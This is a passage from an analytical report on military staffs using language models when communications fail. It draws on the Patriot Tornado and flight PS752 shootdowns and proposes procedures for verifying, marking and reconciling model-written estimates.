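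Selvam's preparations may still help with checking. He took away the staff's computers, wrote their tasks on whiteboards and returned each tool only when someone could say what it was for. His team then wrote procedures for the work, and commanders are to state which tasks people will do and which AI agents will do. A staff that has done a task on a whiteboard is more likely to notice when a model leaves out a step, and can keep working if it switches the model off.

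John Killcommons, who heads the company ZuluCare, presented software that keeps processing scans and writing reports at aid stations and field hospitals after a link fails. The software analyses medical images, so its results would be weak evidence about language models, but its evaluation faces the same problem. His slides, *Edge-Enabled Multimodal Clinical Workflows Under DIL Operational Constraints*, list the planned measures: how long the work takes, which functions stay available, how well records synchronise afterwards and how much extra work this leaves for staff. The measures do not include whether the diagnosis was right. Killcommons concludes that the approach is viable, although he also says that the final figures are still to come.

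The same slides describe a design choice that a military staff should avoid, in which the clinician's screen and way of working stay the same with or without a connection. When the link is lost, the system can no longer choose cloud models and the clinician can no longer consult someone remotely, so only the local models remain. A doctor who can't see the difference may trust a local model's report as much as one from the cloud, or put off seeking a second opinion that is no longer available. A staff officer needs a clear sign that the link has gone, because that is when old files and weaker checks start to matter.

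To try to restore some lost communications links, the Marine Corps will evaluate software from the company Ditto that passes data directly between nearby devices. The evaluation is part of Project Dynamis, which connects troops, sensors and weapons to a shared data network. Intelligence Community News' *USMC evaluates Ditto for Project Dynamis* lists Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and military radios among the connections the software can use, and says the aim is to maintain a common picture of the situation.

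Earlier Dynamis results concern speed. Marines told the U.S. Marine Corps that sharing rocket flight paths digitally had cut the time needed to keep rockets and aircraft apart by up to 80%. Marine documents describe tests with degraded or denied communications, but Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* reports that it was hard to determine whether any test had cut the cloud connection itself.

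### Local models or links between neighbours

Some investors and officers want to give cut-off units the best model they can carry. Sherman Williams, a Navy veteran whose fund invests in defence start-ups, argues in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) that a model 85% as capable as GPT-5 is worth more than GPT-5 in a data centre the unit can't reach. He also points out that Iran has targeted a data centre in Bahrain, so the data centre may fail as well as the link.

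The comparison is fair but limited, and the 85% is only illustrative. EdgeRunner 20B roughly equalled GPT-5 on military knowledge, Gemma 4 31B got about half the best score in MA-Bench, and the best small model in WARBENCH got about a quarter. A unit that can't reach GPT-5 can also do the work by hand, which took longer but gave better answers in the Brazilian exam.

The Army has also taken up the idea of local models. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes a workshop on secure models that are meant for austere conditions and that each level of command could adapt to its missions. Other developers argue that local models aren't enough. In *Future of battlefield AI must be built for disconnection*, Collins (2026) interviewed Andreas Hellander of the company Scaleout about systems that combine local capability with coordination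 between units.

The company Ditto makes the strongest case for direct links between neighbouring units. Eric Hanft, a former infantry officer who works there, told Defense One that two units shouldn't need a distant server to talk to each other. A direct link may do more than a better model to help a unit check an estimate, because it lets the unit compare the estimate with a neighbour's again.

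Such a network can also copy one unit's mistake to every device, so the officer would need to know who made the original report and when. The radios have to transmit, so the network does not help a unit under radio silence.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Another option is to keep language models out of situations where data is likely to be missing. Defense One reports that Anthropic has argued against the use of its models in battle partly because a model may invent missing information when data is wrong or absent. Li and colleagues' experiment only partly supports this concern. Their models mostly made poor plans from the remaining reports instead of inventing information, and telling a model not to invent facts wouldn't fix that problem.

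Anthropic's statement is narrower than this argument. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies allow any lawful use of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) rejected only two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that current models aren't reliable enough for such weapons, but did not mention missing data. He listed intelligence analysis and operational planning, which are both staff work, among the military's existing uses of Anthropic's model, Claude.

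Anthropic made a similar distinction in its later lawsuit. It says in the complaint that Claude can't safely or reliably be used for autonomous lethal warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Common Dreams also quotes the complaint as saying that Anthropic had never tested Claude for those uses.

An unnamed Anthropic official went further in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), worrying chiefly that the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. Military staffs compile such lists, so the objection covers more than weapons that fire by themselves. It also applies to untested use in general, whether or not the unit has a communications link. The official was speaking to a reporter, so the remark carries less weight as company policy than Amodei's signed statement.

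The same article quotes a former senior military official who guessed that each AI company had at most one or two people on site to help users. He thought the rush to deploy the models might explain why nobody was monitoring how they affected users. If nobody was, the Pentagon couldn't tell whether its staffs over-relied on the models even when communications were working.

Anthropic sued after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon also told contractors to remove it, but they learned within a month that they could disregard the instruction for the time being, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August. These decisions did not establish whether Claude is reliable enough for staff work.

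OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) limits the military to models that run in the cloud, which rules out use at the edge, meaning on hardware in the field. OpenAI explains that models on field devices could end up in autonomous lethal weapons, and that cloud deployment lets it check for itself whether the military respects its limits. The document doesn't cite unreliability as a reason for the restriction or say that a model would be unsafe for writing estimates on a laptop, although Defense One presented the restriction as a safeguard against the kind of unreliability that worried Anthropic.

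OpenAI had already released models that anyone can run locally. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two of them, whose licence lets others modify them, and FitzGerald and colleagues built EdgeRunner 20B from the smaller one. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) reports that the models had drawn significant interest from the US military and its contractors by November 2025. Under the Pentagon agreement, a staff that loses communications can therefore still use an OpenAI model, but only an openly released one and without the checks that OpenAI runs in the cloud.

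Most users will form their habits on the connected versions. Oliverio (2026), in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, reports that the Pentagon launched ChatGPT Mil on 31 August 2026 for sensitive but unclassified work. Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* lists summarising guidance and generating reports among its intended uses. An officer might use it for months, with databases and analysts at hand to catch its mistakes, and find it dependable. When the link fails, the officer would have to use a smaller model with older files. The two may look similar on screen, but the officer's sense of when to trust the first may not hold for the second.

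## Inquiries into cut-off units that relied on automated systems

None of the trials with service members cut the link partway through, but in real operations air-defence crews have had to use automated systems when communications were poor or had failed. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet over Kuwait and killed both of its crew. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 and killed all 176 people on board. Neither system used a language model, but in both accidents the crew acted on an incorrect display, and headquarters did not correct it.

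### A missile symbol and about a minute to decide

The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

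The battery's communications suite was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, which had voice and data links. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that a fully connected battery would have had. The inquiry board thought this picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF reply.

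The Patriot's computer had also misclassified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, because its criteria for such missiles were very broad, covering the many types available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The lack of an IFF reply was one of the signs the computer used to identify hostile missiles. The crew's own challenge also went unanswered, but this added little evidence because the same fault explained both missing replies. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that gave the pilot and navigator no warning.

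The Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". This crew's training had focused on generic threats and covered too little about the threats specific to Iraq or how to spot false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had atrophied.

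The crew had therefore learned to trust the system before they reached Kuwait without their radios. The accident shows that such trust can lead to disaster when nobody outside the unit can correct the system, but it doesn't show that losing contact made the crew trust the system more.

### How much the missing radios mattered

The British board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them, but it was more certain about the effect of some than of others. It said a reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the attack. If the crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A better picture of the airspace would only have made a correct identification "more likely".

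The wider picture would have helped mainly before the symbol appeared, because a crew that already knew two Tornados were returning could have doubted the symbol at once. One minute was very little time to ask about it through another battery and wait for an answer.

The poor link may also have made it harder for the battery to get the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But if the power fault had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, the codes would have made no difference.

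The firing rules allowed the crew to shoot without permission from headquarters. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a separate US inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules and not been negligent. US officials attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF. British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

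Other explanations put less weight on the communications link. A working radio would not have narrowed the computer's broad criteria. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, thought Patriot systems had too much autonomy and their operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The board also criticised poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot data with other sensors' data. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot friendly-fire incidents as one of four cases to argue that the way armed forces buy and develop software contributes to accidents.

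### Twenty seconds without a reply

On the morning of 8 January 2020, Iran's air defences were on high alert. About four hours before flight 752 took off, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and it expected a counterstrike. Iran AAIB's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2021), the final report of the country's accident investigation board, gives the following account.

At 04:54 an air-defence unit moved its Tor-M1 missile launcher about 100 metres, and the crew failed to realign it with north, so the directions on its display were off by 105 degrees. The unit stayed on standby until 06:07, and the airliner took off at 06:12. About two minutes later, the operator saw the airliner as a target on a bearing of 250 degrees, roughly west-southwest, when it was actually to the southeast, on a bearing of 143 degrees. These bearings differ by 107 degrees, the error that DW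 had reported from an earlier Iranian document. The two-degree difference from the 105-degree figure would have made little difference to what the operator saw.

At 06:14:19 the operator announced the target over the command centre's network. The message never reached the centre and isn't in its recordings. Twenty seconds later, having received no reply, he decided that the target was a threat and fired a missile. He saw the target continue on its course and fired a second missile 30 seconds after the first.

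Iranian investigators later watched a simulation that tested the effect of the alignment error. A Boeing 737 twice flew a similar route past two launchers at the original site, one aligned correctly and the other with the original error. Operators of the correctly aligned launcher saw the aircraft coming from the airport, while those using the other saw it coming from the west. This is good evidence that the error changed the target's apparent direction. The report describes no run in which the operator received a reply, so the simulation doesn't show whether a working link would have prevented the launch.

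A reply could have made a difference because the military had the information the operator needed. According to the Iranian report, air-defence officials had cleared the flight before it started its engines, and a military coordination centre was receiving civil radar data that included the flight's details.

The unit's procedure was to engage only targets that the command centre assigned to it, so the failed message alone should not have led to a launch. The Patriot crew's rules, by contrast, let them fire when they believed they were under attack. A lost link can therefore stop a crew from acting or leave it to act alone, depending on the rules.

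The operator also had evidence that didn't depend on the link. Rappler reports that Iran said in an earlier document that he could still have identified an airliner even though its direction was displayed wrongly. When the first missile exploded, the aircraft was about 4,400 feet above the ground, climbing, and flying at 250 knots, which is slow for a cruise missile. The alignment error shouldn't have affected its displayed height and speed.

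### Where Canada disputes Iran's account

In Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a team of Canadian officials with access to classified intelligence examined Iran's claims. They accepted that the launcher was probably misaligned and that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target. They found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that he fired without approval. They disputed or questioned several other parts of the account:

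- **The failed message.** The team couldn't confirm that the operator had tried to send it. A communications failure should also have affected other air-defence units, but Iran reported no such problems. The team found no evidence of jamming and thought an overloaded network or command post was more likely.
- **The time on standby.** The team doubted that a unit on high alert would have stayed on standby for more than an hour. Four other airliners took off between 04:54 and the departure of flight 752. If the launcher was operating, its command should have had several chances to notice that it was reporting aircraft in the wrong place.
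- **The cause of the misalignment.** The launcher would probably have moved 100 metres under its own power, and such systems don't normally need realigning after so short a move.
- **The time to decide.** An Iranian general, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that the operator had ten seconds. The Canadian timeline puts the misidentification at 06:13:56, which is 43 seconds before the first launch.

The Canadian team also said Iran's focus on the operator left out failures by his superiors. Ukraine called the Iranian report "a cynical attempt to hide (the) true causes", according to SpaceWar. Much of Iran's account came from the military that fired the missiles. Canada had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations, and its team had no access to the launcher, its recordings or the crew.

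These disputes make flight 752 weaker evidence about lost links than the Tornado case. If the operator never called the command centre, or the centre was too busy to answer, the fault lay in procedure or staffing, and a working radio might not have prevented it.

### From a symbol to an estimate

Neither crew had outside information to check their display against. A staff with an outdated fuel return has a similar problem, because its model and its check of the model's support both rely on that return. In the Patriot case, the computer and the crew's challenge both relied on the same IFF, which was not responding.

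The operator near Tehran could also have compared the target's direction with its height and speed. Canada's experts suggested that he was fixated on a sector that appeared to face Iraq, which may explain why he missed the inconsistency. The launcher normally had a crew of three or four, so having other people nearby may not have helped. A staff officer can make a similar check by comparing a model's fuel estimate with the distance a brigade has driven.

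He also took silence as a reason to rely on his own judgment. A staff might do the same if headquarters doesn't answer a question, but the lack of a reply isn't evidence for or against the estimate.

The biggest difference between these crews and a staff is time. An officer with two hours can send someone to count the fuel trucks, but an air-defence crew with a minute can't make that kind of check. The Patriot's radar kept tracking the Tornado, so waiting alone would probably have corrected the display. A disconnected model's files just get older, so waiting helps a staff only if someone uses the time to get new information.

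The Patriot crews also had much less to read, because the computers display their conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The icons appear without reasons, so the crew had no argument that might have persuaded them and no text to check for contradictions. The accident therefore can't show whether people rely more on a model's explanation when they lose other sources.

Flight 752 provides even less evidence about explanations, because the operator himself seems to have decided that the target was hostile. He trusted a misaligned instrument, which is more like trusting an outdated map than accepting a model's conclusion.

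The Iranian investigators suggested that people are more prone to mistakes just after conditions change, and that those already on shift are affected more than those who start afterwards. The same could be true of a staff in the first hours after a link fails, but the investigators were discussing a rise in the alert level and offered no measurements to support the idea.

### Crews that held their fire

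Inquiries study these crews because they fired. If a cut-off crew doubts a false missile symbol and waits, the aircraft lands safely and there may be no inquiry. Iran's AAIB acknowledged this problem, noting that investigators had not studied misidentifications and failed firings that "passed off well".

The figures from the 2003 war also don't show how often a Patriot crew saw a false threat and held fire. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory found that 18% of Patriot engagements were friendly fire. This fits the U.S. Army's (2004) count of nine successful intercepts of Iraqi missiles and two friendly-fire incidents, or 2 in 11. Both figures cover only cases in which a battery fired, though coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties during the war and 54 Patriot batteries were deployed across eight countries.

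The Tornado inquiry would look the same whether cut-off batteries had held fire on one other false missile or on 199, but their error rate would be 50% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. If people check machines less when checking becomes harder, cut-off crews should fire at a larger share of false targets than connected crews. Testing this would require both groups' false alarms, including the harmless ones.

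It is hard to find a documented case of a cut-off crew that rightly doubted its machine. The best-known case of rightful doubt, recounted in Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, is from September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system falsely reported a US nuclear missile launch. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false and told his superiors. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more missiles than the few the system reported. He used general knowledge to doubt a machine, as an officer might reject an absurd fuel figure. But he had a working telephone line to his superiors, so the case doesn't show what a cut-off crew would do.

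The Iranian launcher might be a closer case. If Canada is right that it was already operating when the four earlier airliners took off, its crew probably saw them in the wrong direction too, but did not fire. They may have doubted the display, or headquarters may have identified the aircraft for them. Iran has not given outside investigators access to the launcher's recordings, which might show why the crew did not fire.

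## Procedures for a staff that is cut off

Military staffs had to work with late and doubtful reports long before language models existed, and their manuals contain rules for doing so. A staff can follow most of these rules without a communications link. But the rules were written for reports from people and sensors, so a staff that uses a model has to adapt them.

### What the manuals offer

The US Army's main rules on running estimates are in three manuals. ADP 5-0 (2019) defines the estimate, FM 5-0 (2022) lists its contents, and FM 6-0 (2022) warns that staffs who neglect their estimates may produce flawed plans or bad decisions. *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, by Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, adds that units without a high-level network must be ready to distribute estimates "in an analog manner", which in practice means on paper or by voice.

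Marshall (2011), in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution*, quotes the distinction US joint doctrine makes between facts and assumptions. A fact is something the staff knows to be true, such as a unit's verified location. An assumption is something planners treat as true because they lack the facts. By this test, a fuel figure that a unit reported on Tuesday is a fact only about that day. If the staff still relies on it on Thursday, they are making an assumption, even if the model quotes the figure correctly.

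A staff can't check every assumption. Barton (2025) explains in *MDMP & Risk* that doctrine calls an assumption "critical" only if it is probably true and planning can't continue without it. The staff should try to turn critical assumptions into facts by sending questions or scouts. Barton would list only those that could make the plan much harder or create an opportunity.

Under the ratification draft of NATO's *AJP-2.1*, intelligence staff grade each report twice. A letter from A to E gives the reliability of the source, and a number from 1 to 5 gives the credibility of the information. Staff use F or 6 when they cannot judge reliability or credibility. A probably true report from a usually reliable source gets B2. Analysts must keep the two grades independent, since a reliable source can pass on a false report. The grade has no date, so a staff should write one beside it, because a B2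 report of an enemy column at a crossroads may be worthless by the next morning.

The draft also separates probability from confidence. "Likely" means a chance of 60% to 90%, and "highly likely" means more than 90%. High confidence requires good information from several kinds of collection, while low confidence means the information is fragmentary or its sources are dubious. A model can write "highly likely" without evidence to support it, so an officer should choose the probability and confidence terms after reading the reports.

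Many organisations plan four communication routes in advance: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency, or PACE. CISA's *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023) presents the scheme as a way to prepare backups. Modern War Institute's *PACE Communications Card (MDS2)* (2025) is a sample card for an army division, though it isn't doctrine. On that card, supply reports go over a data network, with email, then voice, then paper carried by a convoy as backups.

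A plan like this can fail when a unit needs it. Bradley and Almanza, in *PACE on Paper, Silence on the Gun Line*, describe a 2024 exercise in California in which a faulty network component left their corps headquarters without voice, data or a backup link to its division for four days. They call PACE planning a routine "check-the-box" exercise and blame backups that depend on the same network and too little practice. Both officers are arguing for more equipment and technical staff, but the four-day outage is still strong evidence that backups can fail.

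### Rules for model-written text

The Army manuals that Villanueva and colleagues cite predate ChatGPT, and NATO's draft relies on definitions from 2014. Three captains who used AI tools on a brigade staff during a training exercise in Louisiana wrote for the Modern War Institute that FM 5-0 "will eventually require a chapter" on the subject. The manual therefore seems to have no such chapter yet.

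Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, revised in December 2024, covers how US intelligence agencies cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems, Federal News Network reports. According to a summary by Pangea Research, analysts must treat an AI tool as a source and give details such as its version and the prompt. They must also keep, for at least a year, a copy of any fast-changing source that shaped their conclusions. The standard applies to intelligence products that use public or commercial information, so it wouldn't cover a brigade's fuel estimate. It also deals with documenting a model's output rather than checking it.

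Citing the model as a source could also mislead a field staff. If a model summarises one patrol report and the estimate cites both the report and the model, the claim seems to have two sources. NATO's draft warns about circular reporting, which can happen when several units pass on the same original report. A staff can avoid adding to the problem by grading the patrol report and recording the model only as the tool that summarised it.

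Manuals may soon contain text first drafted by a model. Army doctrine writers were using generative AI by February 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*. Their director says that people will review every line. Stenson reports that an AI-written question for a doctrine test relied on an outdated manual, and that the user caught the error only because they were an expert. A manual is still a good check on a model, but a less independent one if a similar model helped draft it.

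### Before the cut

The staff's most useful preparation is to record, for every document it stores, when the information was true and when it reached the machine. A report that arrived at noon may describe what a patrol saw at dawn. The software can then show both times beside every passage it retrieves, and each estimate can begin with the time of the last successful update. Even connected staffs have trouble keeping information current. Training observers quoted by Small Wars Journal found that events moved so fast that working groups' results were out of date before the decision meetings that used them.

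The last update may be older than the staff thinks. On the sample PACE card, units check the network every 15 minutes and switch to the alternate route after missing two checks in a row. By that rule alone, a complete failure could go unnoticed for up to 30 minutes. When the staff learns of a cut, it should therefore find the last successful exchange and treat every later remote check as doubtful.

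A staff should also test the exact model it will carry on questions whose answers it already knows. The captains in Louisiana recorded some errors worth testing for: wrong unit designations, reversed phase lines (the lines on a map that mark stages of an advance), invented names for control measures, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. Some questions should have no answer in the files, to check whether the model's response indicates that the answer is missing, and others should draw on two versions of the same report, to check whether the model uses the newer one. Army doctrine writers told Task & Purpose that the AI error they see most is an invented source. A printed list of every stored document would let an officer catch many invented sources in seconds.

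A model that answers 50 test questions without a mistake could still have a true error rate of about 6% on similar questions. A short test is more useful for finding the kinds of question a model gets wrong than for showing that it is reliable, because the staff can then check its answers to those kinds of question first.

While the link still works, the staff can also send its assumptions to higher headquarters. According to Marine Corps University's *Develop Assumptions*, Marine planners do this where possible so that the higher commander understands the risks a subordinate is accepting. If both headquarters keep the same numbered list, the higher one can later broadcast "14 false" to report that assumption 14 is wrong, without waiting for a question. A unit under radio silence could receive that correction without transmitting.

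### Checking with what is at hand

Some of the most important claims in an estimate are about things the unit can see. A soldier with a dipstick can measure the fuel on hand, and a driver can report whether a road is open. The staff should write down what each person saw, where and when, and keep that record separate from the model's inferences from it.

Staff can catch another group of errors with paper alone. The captains say their section chiefs caught the mistakes in the AI drafts because they refused to treat the output as validated. An officer without a link could find the same mistakes by comparing names and phase lines with the original order and working out travel times from the map. A convoy that averages 15 kilometres an hour needs two hours to travel 30 kilometres, so a draft that allows 75 minutes is wrong. But the captains had a working connection, and they don't say how many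 errors they found or whether they missed any.

A neighbouring unit can answer questions that the staff cannot answer from the map or the files. The staff should ask what the neighbour saw and when, because a neighbour who merely agrees may be relying on the same corps report. On the sample card, crews who have lost their digital links must check fire missions with an adjacent unit by voice or runner, and the staff could ask about a bridge in the same way.

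Liaison officers, local police and truck drivers may know things that no file contains, such as which ford floods after rain. NATO's grades work well for these sources. The staff grades a stranger's reliability F because nobody can judge it, but can still rate the report's credibility by comparing it with the map and the weather. The person may be lying, or may tell the enemy which crossing interested the brigade. Asking about several crossings partly hides that interest.

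Officers should ask these people before showing them the model's answer. In the experiments on the public, wrong explanations often led readers to accept wrong answers. A driver who has just read a confident but wrong paragraph about the northern road may also accept it.

### One short message: an illustration

Suppose a brigade has lost everything except a narrow text link. It has three doubtful claims in its estimate and has to decide which to ask about first. A simple rule gives each claim a priority:

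priority = chance of error × loss if wrong × chance that the check catches the error ÷ message length

All the numbers in this example are invented, and the loss is on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Claim | Chance of error | Loss | Chance the check catches it | Characters | Priority per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring unit's position | 0.2 | 9 | 0.95 | 100 | 1.71 |
| Enemy has no bridging equipment | 0.3 | 10 | 0.9 | 400 | 0.68 |
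| Fuel on hand | – | – | – | – | Measure it; no message needed |

The question about the neighbour goes first. The bridging question would prevent more loss in total (2.70 against 1.71) but less for its length. It is four times as long because the analyst needs to know which river, enemy unit and earlier report the brigade means.

Dividing by length makes sense when nobody knows how long the link will last. If the brigade knows it can send exactly 400 characters, only one question will fit, so it should ask about bridging instead, because that question is worth more. With 500 characters, it can send both.

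Preparation can also change the order. If the two headquarters share a numbered list of claims, the staff might be able to shorten the bridging question to 100 characters, which would raise its priority to 2.70 and put it first. The staff also has to know what the link accepts. On the sample card, the alternate satellite route carries "metadata only, no free text", so an ordinary written question might not be allowed.

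The staff should base the chances of error on the age and origin of the reports and on the model's record on questions with known answers. Suppose a neighbouring unit moves about every nine hours and last reported two hours ago. The formula used earlier for ageing documents, 1 − e^(−ρt), gives a 20% chance that its reported position is out of date. After six hours without a report, the chance is 49%, so the staff should recalculate the list as time passes.

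### When the model sets its own priorities

Taking the chance of error from the model's stated confidence can ruin the ranking, although it would be easier. Suppose the model finds one clear report of the neighbour's position and gives its confidence as 98%. The chance of error falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the priority from 1.71 to 0.17. The bridging question now goes first, although the staff has learned nothing new about the neighbour. The order flips once the stated confidence exceeds about 92%.

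The rule therefore puts a model's most confident mistakes at the back of the queue. Outdated reports are especially likely to end up there, because the model can quote them clearly and they will pass the automatic checks. If the link closes before anyone reviews them, nobody will learn that the model's confidence was misplaced.

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes software built for a similar problem. A cheap checker scores each answer. The software accepts high scores, rejects low ones and sends those in between to an expensive source that is always right. A checker that does well on easy questions may score wrong answers too high when the questions get harder, so the software also sends a small random share of the accepted answers to the expensive source. If those answers turn out to be wrong, the software raises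 the score needed for acceptance.

The paper proves limits on how often the software accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. On reasoning benchmarks, the software was more accurate and used fewer resources than any single checker. However, the paper assumes that its resource-intensive source always replies and is always right, which no staff can expect of an analyst on a bad link. A brigade that sends four questions a day and picks one in ten at random would average one random check every two and a half days. It would learn more by doing these checks while the full link is still up.

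### Whether to transmit at all

Any question sent by radio may help the enemy find the headquarters. Bradley and Almanza write that in the next war "every transmission risks detection", and point to Ukraine, where static headquarters with large electronic signatures were vulnerable to precision fire. The sample card limits satellite transmissions to 30 seconds.

On the same illustrative scale, the question about the neighbour prevents an average loss of 1.71. If losing the headquarters counts as 100, the question is worth sending only if the transmission adds less than 1.71 percentage points to the chance of losing the headquarters. If both questions fit into one burst, the limit rises to 4.41 points, so it makes sense to save up questions and send them together unless one of them can't wait.

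Nobody in a field headquarters can estimate that added chance to within a percentage point, but the calculation is still a useful reminder that a check can do more harm than the error it would find. When a check might do more harm, the staff can send the question by courier or plan as though the claim were false.

### Marks that people still read

A claim that nobody could check needs a mark, or the commander will treat it like a measured fuel level. But almost everything in an estimate made without communications is unchecked in some way, and a commander who sees the same mark on every line will soon ignore it.

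*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, 1993), published by the research institute RAND, gives a test for choosing among assumptions. According to the summary in The Lateral Lens' *Assumption-Based Planning*, an assumption is important if negating it would significantly change the plan. A staff could mark only the unchecked claims that meet this test and log the rest. It would mark the neighbour's position if the brigade plans to fire near it, but not the colour of a village's water tower.

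When only some claims in an estimate are marked, a commander may assume the others have been checked. The estimate should explain what the absence of a mark means. Each mark should also give more detail than "unverified". With "Last report Tuesday 06:00; analyst not reachable", the commander knows how old the claim is and why nobody checked it.

Important assumptions often go unwritten, and The Lateral Lens points out that planners tend to treat them as facts. Models have a similar weakness. Their briefs in MA-Bench often left out what the commander still needed to know. An officer should go through a standard list of topics, such as terrain, civilians and weather, and ask what the plan assumes about each.

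### Plans that survive an error

If nobody can check an important claim, the commander can choose a plan that would still work if the claim were false. Suppose the brigade wants to attack with all its companies because the model estimates that the enemy can't bridge the river on the brigade's flank. If the estimate is wrong, the loss is 10. Leaving one company at the river might reduce the loss to 4. With a 30% chance of error, this would reduce the average loss by 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, so it is worth doing if the company's absence sets the attack back by less than 1.8.

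The company can also help check the estimate. Barton advises staffs to review their assumptions at each turn of a war game and to link the important ones to decision points. Here, the commander could decide in advance to commit the reserve if the company sees bridging trucks. The brigade would then learn of the error from its own soldiers, without needing an analyst.

Caution can also do harm, because a brigade that plans for every unchecked claim to be false will leave companies at every river and have no troops left for an attack. A safer plan is most justified when a false claim would lead to a large loss and guarding against it takes few resources.

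### After the link returns

When the link comes back, the staff has a queue of unchecked claims and a lot of new data. It should start with the claims behind decisions that somebody can still change. For example, it should check a claim that sent a convoy toward an empty fuel point before a claim about a position that the brigade left yesterday.

For each claim, the staff need to know whether it was true when they used it and whether it is still true. If a bridge was intact on Wednesday but fell on Thursday, Wednesday's decision to rely on it was sound, but any plan that still relies on it needs to change. Checking both requires the old files, so the software should save a copy before it loads the new ones.

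The staff needs a log that lists the numbered claims behind each decision so that it can trace the effects of an error. If claim 14 was false, an officer can search the log for 14 and find the order that relied on it. The staff then has to send the correction to the battalions that received the order, since they may have copied the figure into their own paper estimates, but some battalions may still have no link.

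A brigade can also pass its model's errors up to higher headquarters. If it sends the model's guess about the enemy as a report, an analyst there may add it to the shared picture. The brigade could then download its own guess and take it as confirmation. The brigade should send the original observations first and label the model's conclusions as such.

The staff can also count how often each kind of claim was wrong and use the results to rank claims the next time it is cut off. Error rates from the queue alone would be distorted, because the staff put its doubtful claims there. The staff should therefore add a random sample of claims that everyone accepted. Hajihashemi and Shen sample accepted answers for the same reason.

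### Which steps have been tested

| Step | Nearest evidence | What still rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Show stored passages with their dates | In the Australian experiment, readers with passages caught more errors than readers with explanations | Whether dates help readers to notice old information |
| Estimate errors from the age of a report | The formula did moderately well at finding public facts that had changed | How quickly military facts change |
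| Compare drafts with the order and the map | The Modern War Institute captains report catching errors | How many errors staffs miss, especially when tired |
| Check some accepted claims at random | Hajihashemi and Shen have proofs and benchmark results | Whether it works with few questions and fallible analysts |
| Fall back to other communications | Bradley and Almanza report a four-day failure | Whether more practice leads to better checking |
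| Rank claims for a thin link, mark them, plan for errors and reconcile afterwards | Planning doctrine and arithmetic | Whether any of these improves decisions made with a model |

Marking unchecked claims would be one of the easiest steps to test. Two groups of officers could receive the same estimate with the same ten planted errors. One group's copy would have every unchecked claim marked, and the other's only those that would change the plan. Researchers could then compare how many errors each group questioned and how many correct claims it rejected to see which kind of marking works better.
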